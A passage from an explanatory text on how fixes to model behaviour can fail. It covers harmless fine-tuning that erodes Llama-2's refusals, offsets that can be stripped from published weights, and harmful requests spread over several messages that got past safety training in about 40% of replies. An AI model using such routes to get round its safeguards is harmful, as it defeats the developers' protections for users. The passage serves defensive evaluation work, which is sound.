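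Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat model on harmless data and measured how often it then answered harmful requests. Training it to summarise conversations raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and training it to solve maths problems raised it to 3.3%. Gemma barely changed, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of Llama's responses kept its rate at 3.2% after the summary training, and the summaries were almost as good.

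An offset is more durable in one respect, because the software adds it outside the network, where fine-tuning can't erase it. But fine-tuning can still shift the logits so far that the old offset is too small. And if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs them can leave the offset out.

An output fix can also miss a second way of getting information out of the model. Google's block stopped the word "gorilla" but not a page of matching photographs. Some years after the Photos incident, according to a former employee, a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and the company corrected it before release. Whether or not the two products shared a model, a block on one app's labels could not have protected the other. With language models, the second way may just be a different kind of question. Tam points out that studies often find a lean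 to the left when they make models agree or disagree with political statements, while the same kind of model gives balanced answers to open questions. A correction that a developer has tested only on open questions may have no effect on multiple-choice answers.

The last is length, because a correction to the opening of a response affects the text less as the response grows, and in a conversation of many turns the model has to begin many new responses. The original Llama model in Ma and colleagues' tests had been through safety training, but about 40% of its replies were unsafe when users spread a harmful request over several messages.

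In other settings, what stays inside the model is harmless. The clinic's winter offset left no fault in the model, because only the share of infected patients had changed. The bank's message router produces one label per message, and if nobody else can read its scores or retrain it, only the quality of that label matters. A developer can put a chatbot in a similar position by having the software respond to a refusal decision with a standard message and end the turn. The model then never writes the later tokens that shallow training fails to reach. This protects only against requests the model refuses, so the developer still has to measure how many harmful ones it accepts.

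A developer who isn't sure which situation applies can list every route by which information leaves the model, including search results, stored vectors, multiple-choice answers and the later parts of long replies, and run the same test cases through each. A probe on the internal vectors is also useful, but it can find knowledge that never affects the model's output, as it did with Llama's neutral answers. A positive result therefore justifies testing the outputs more widely but doesn't prove that the correction has failed.
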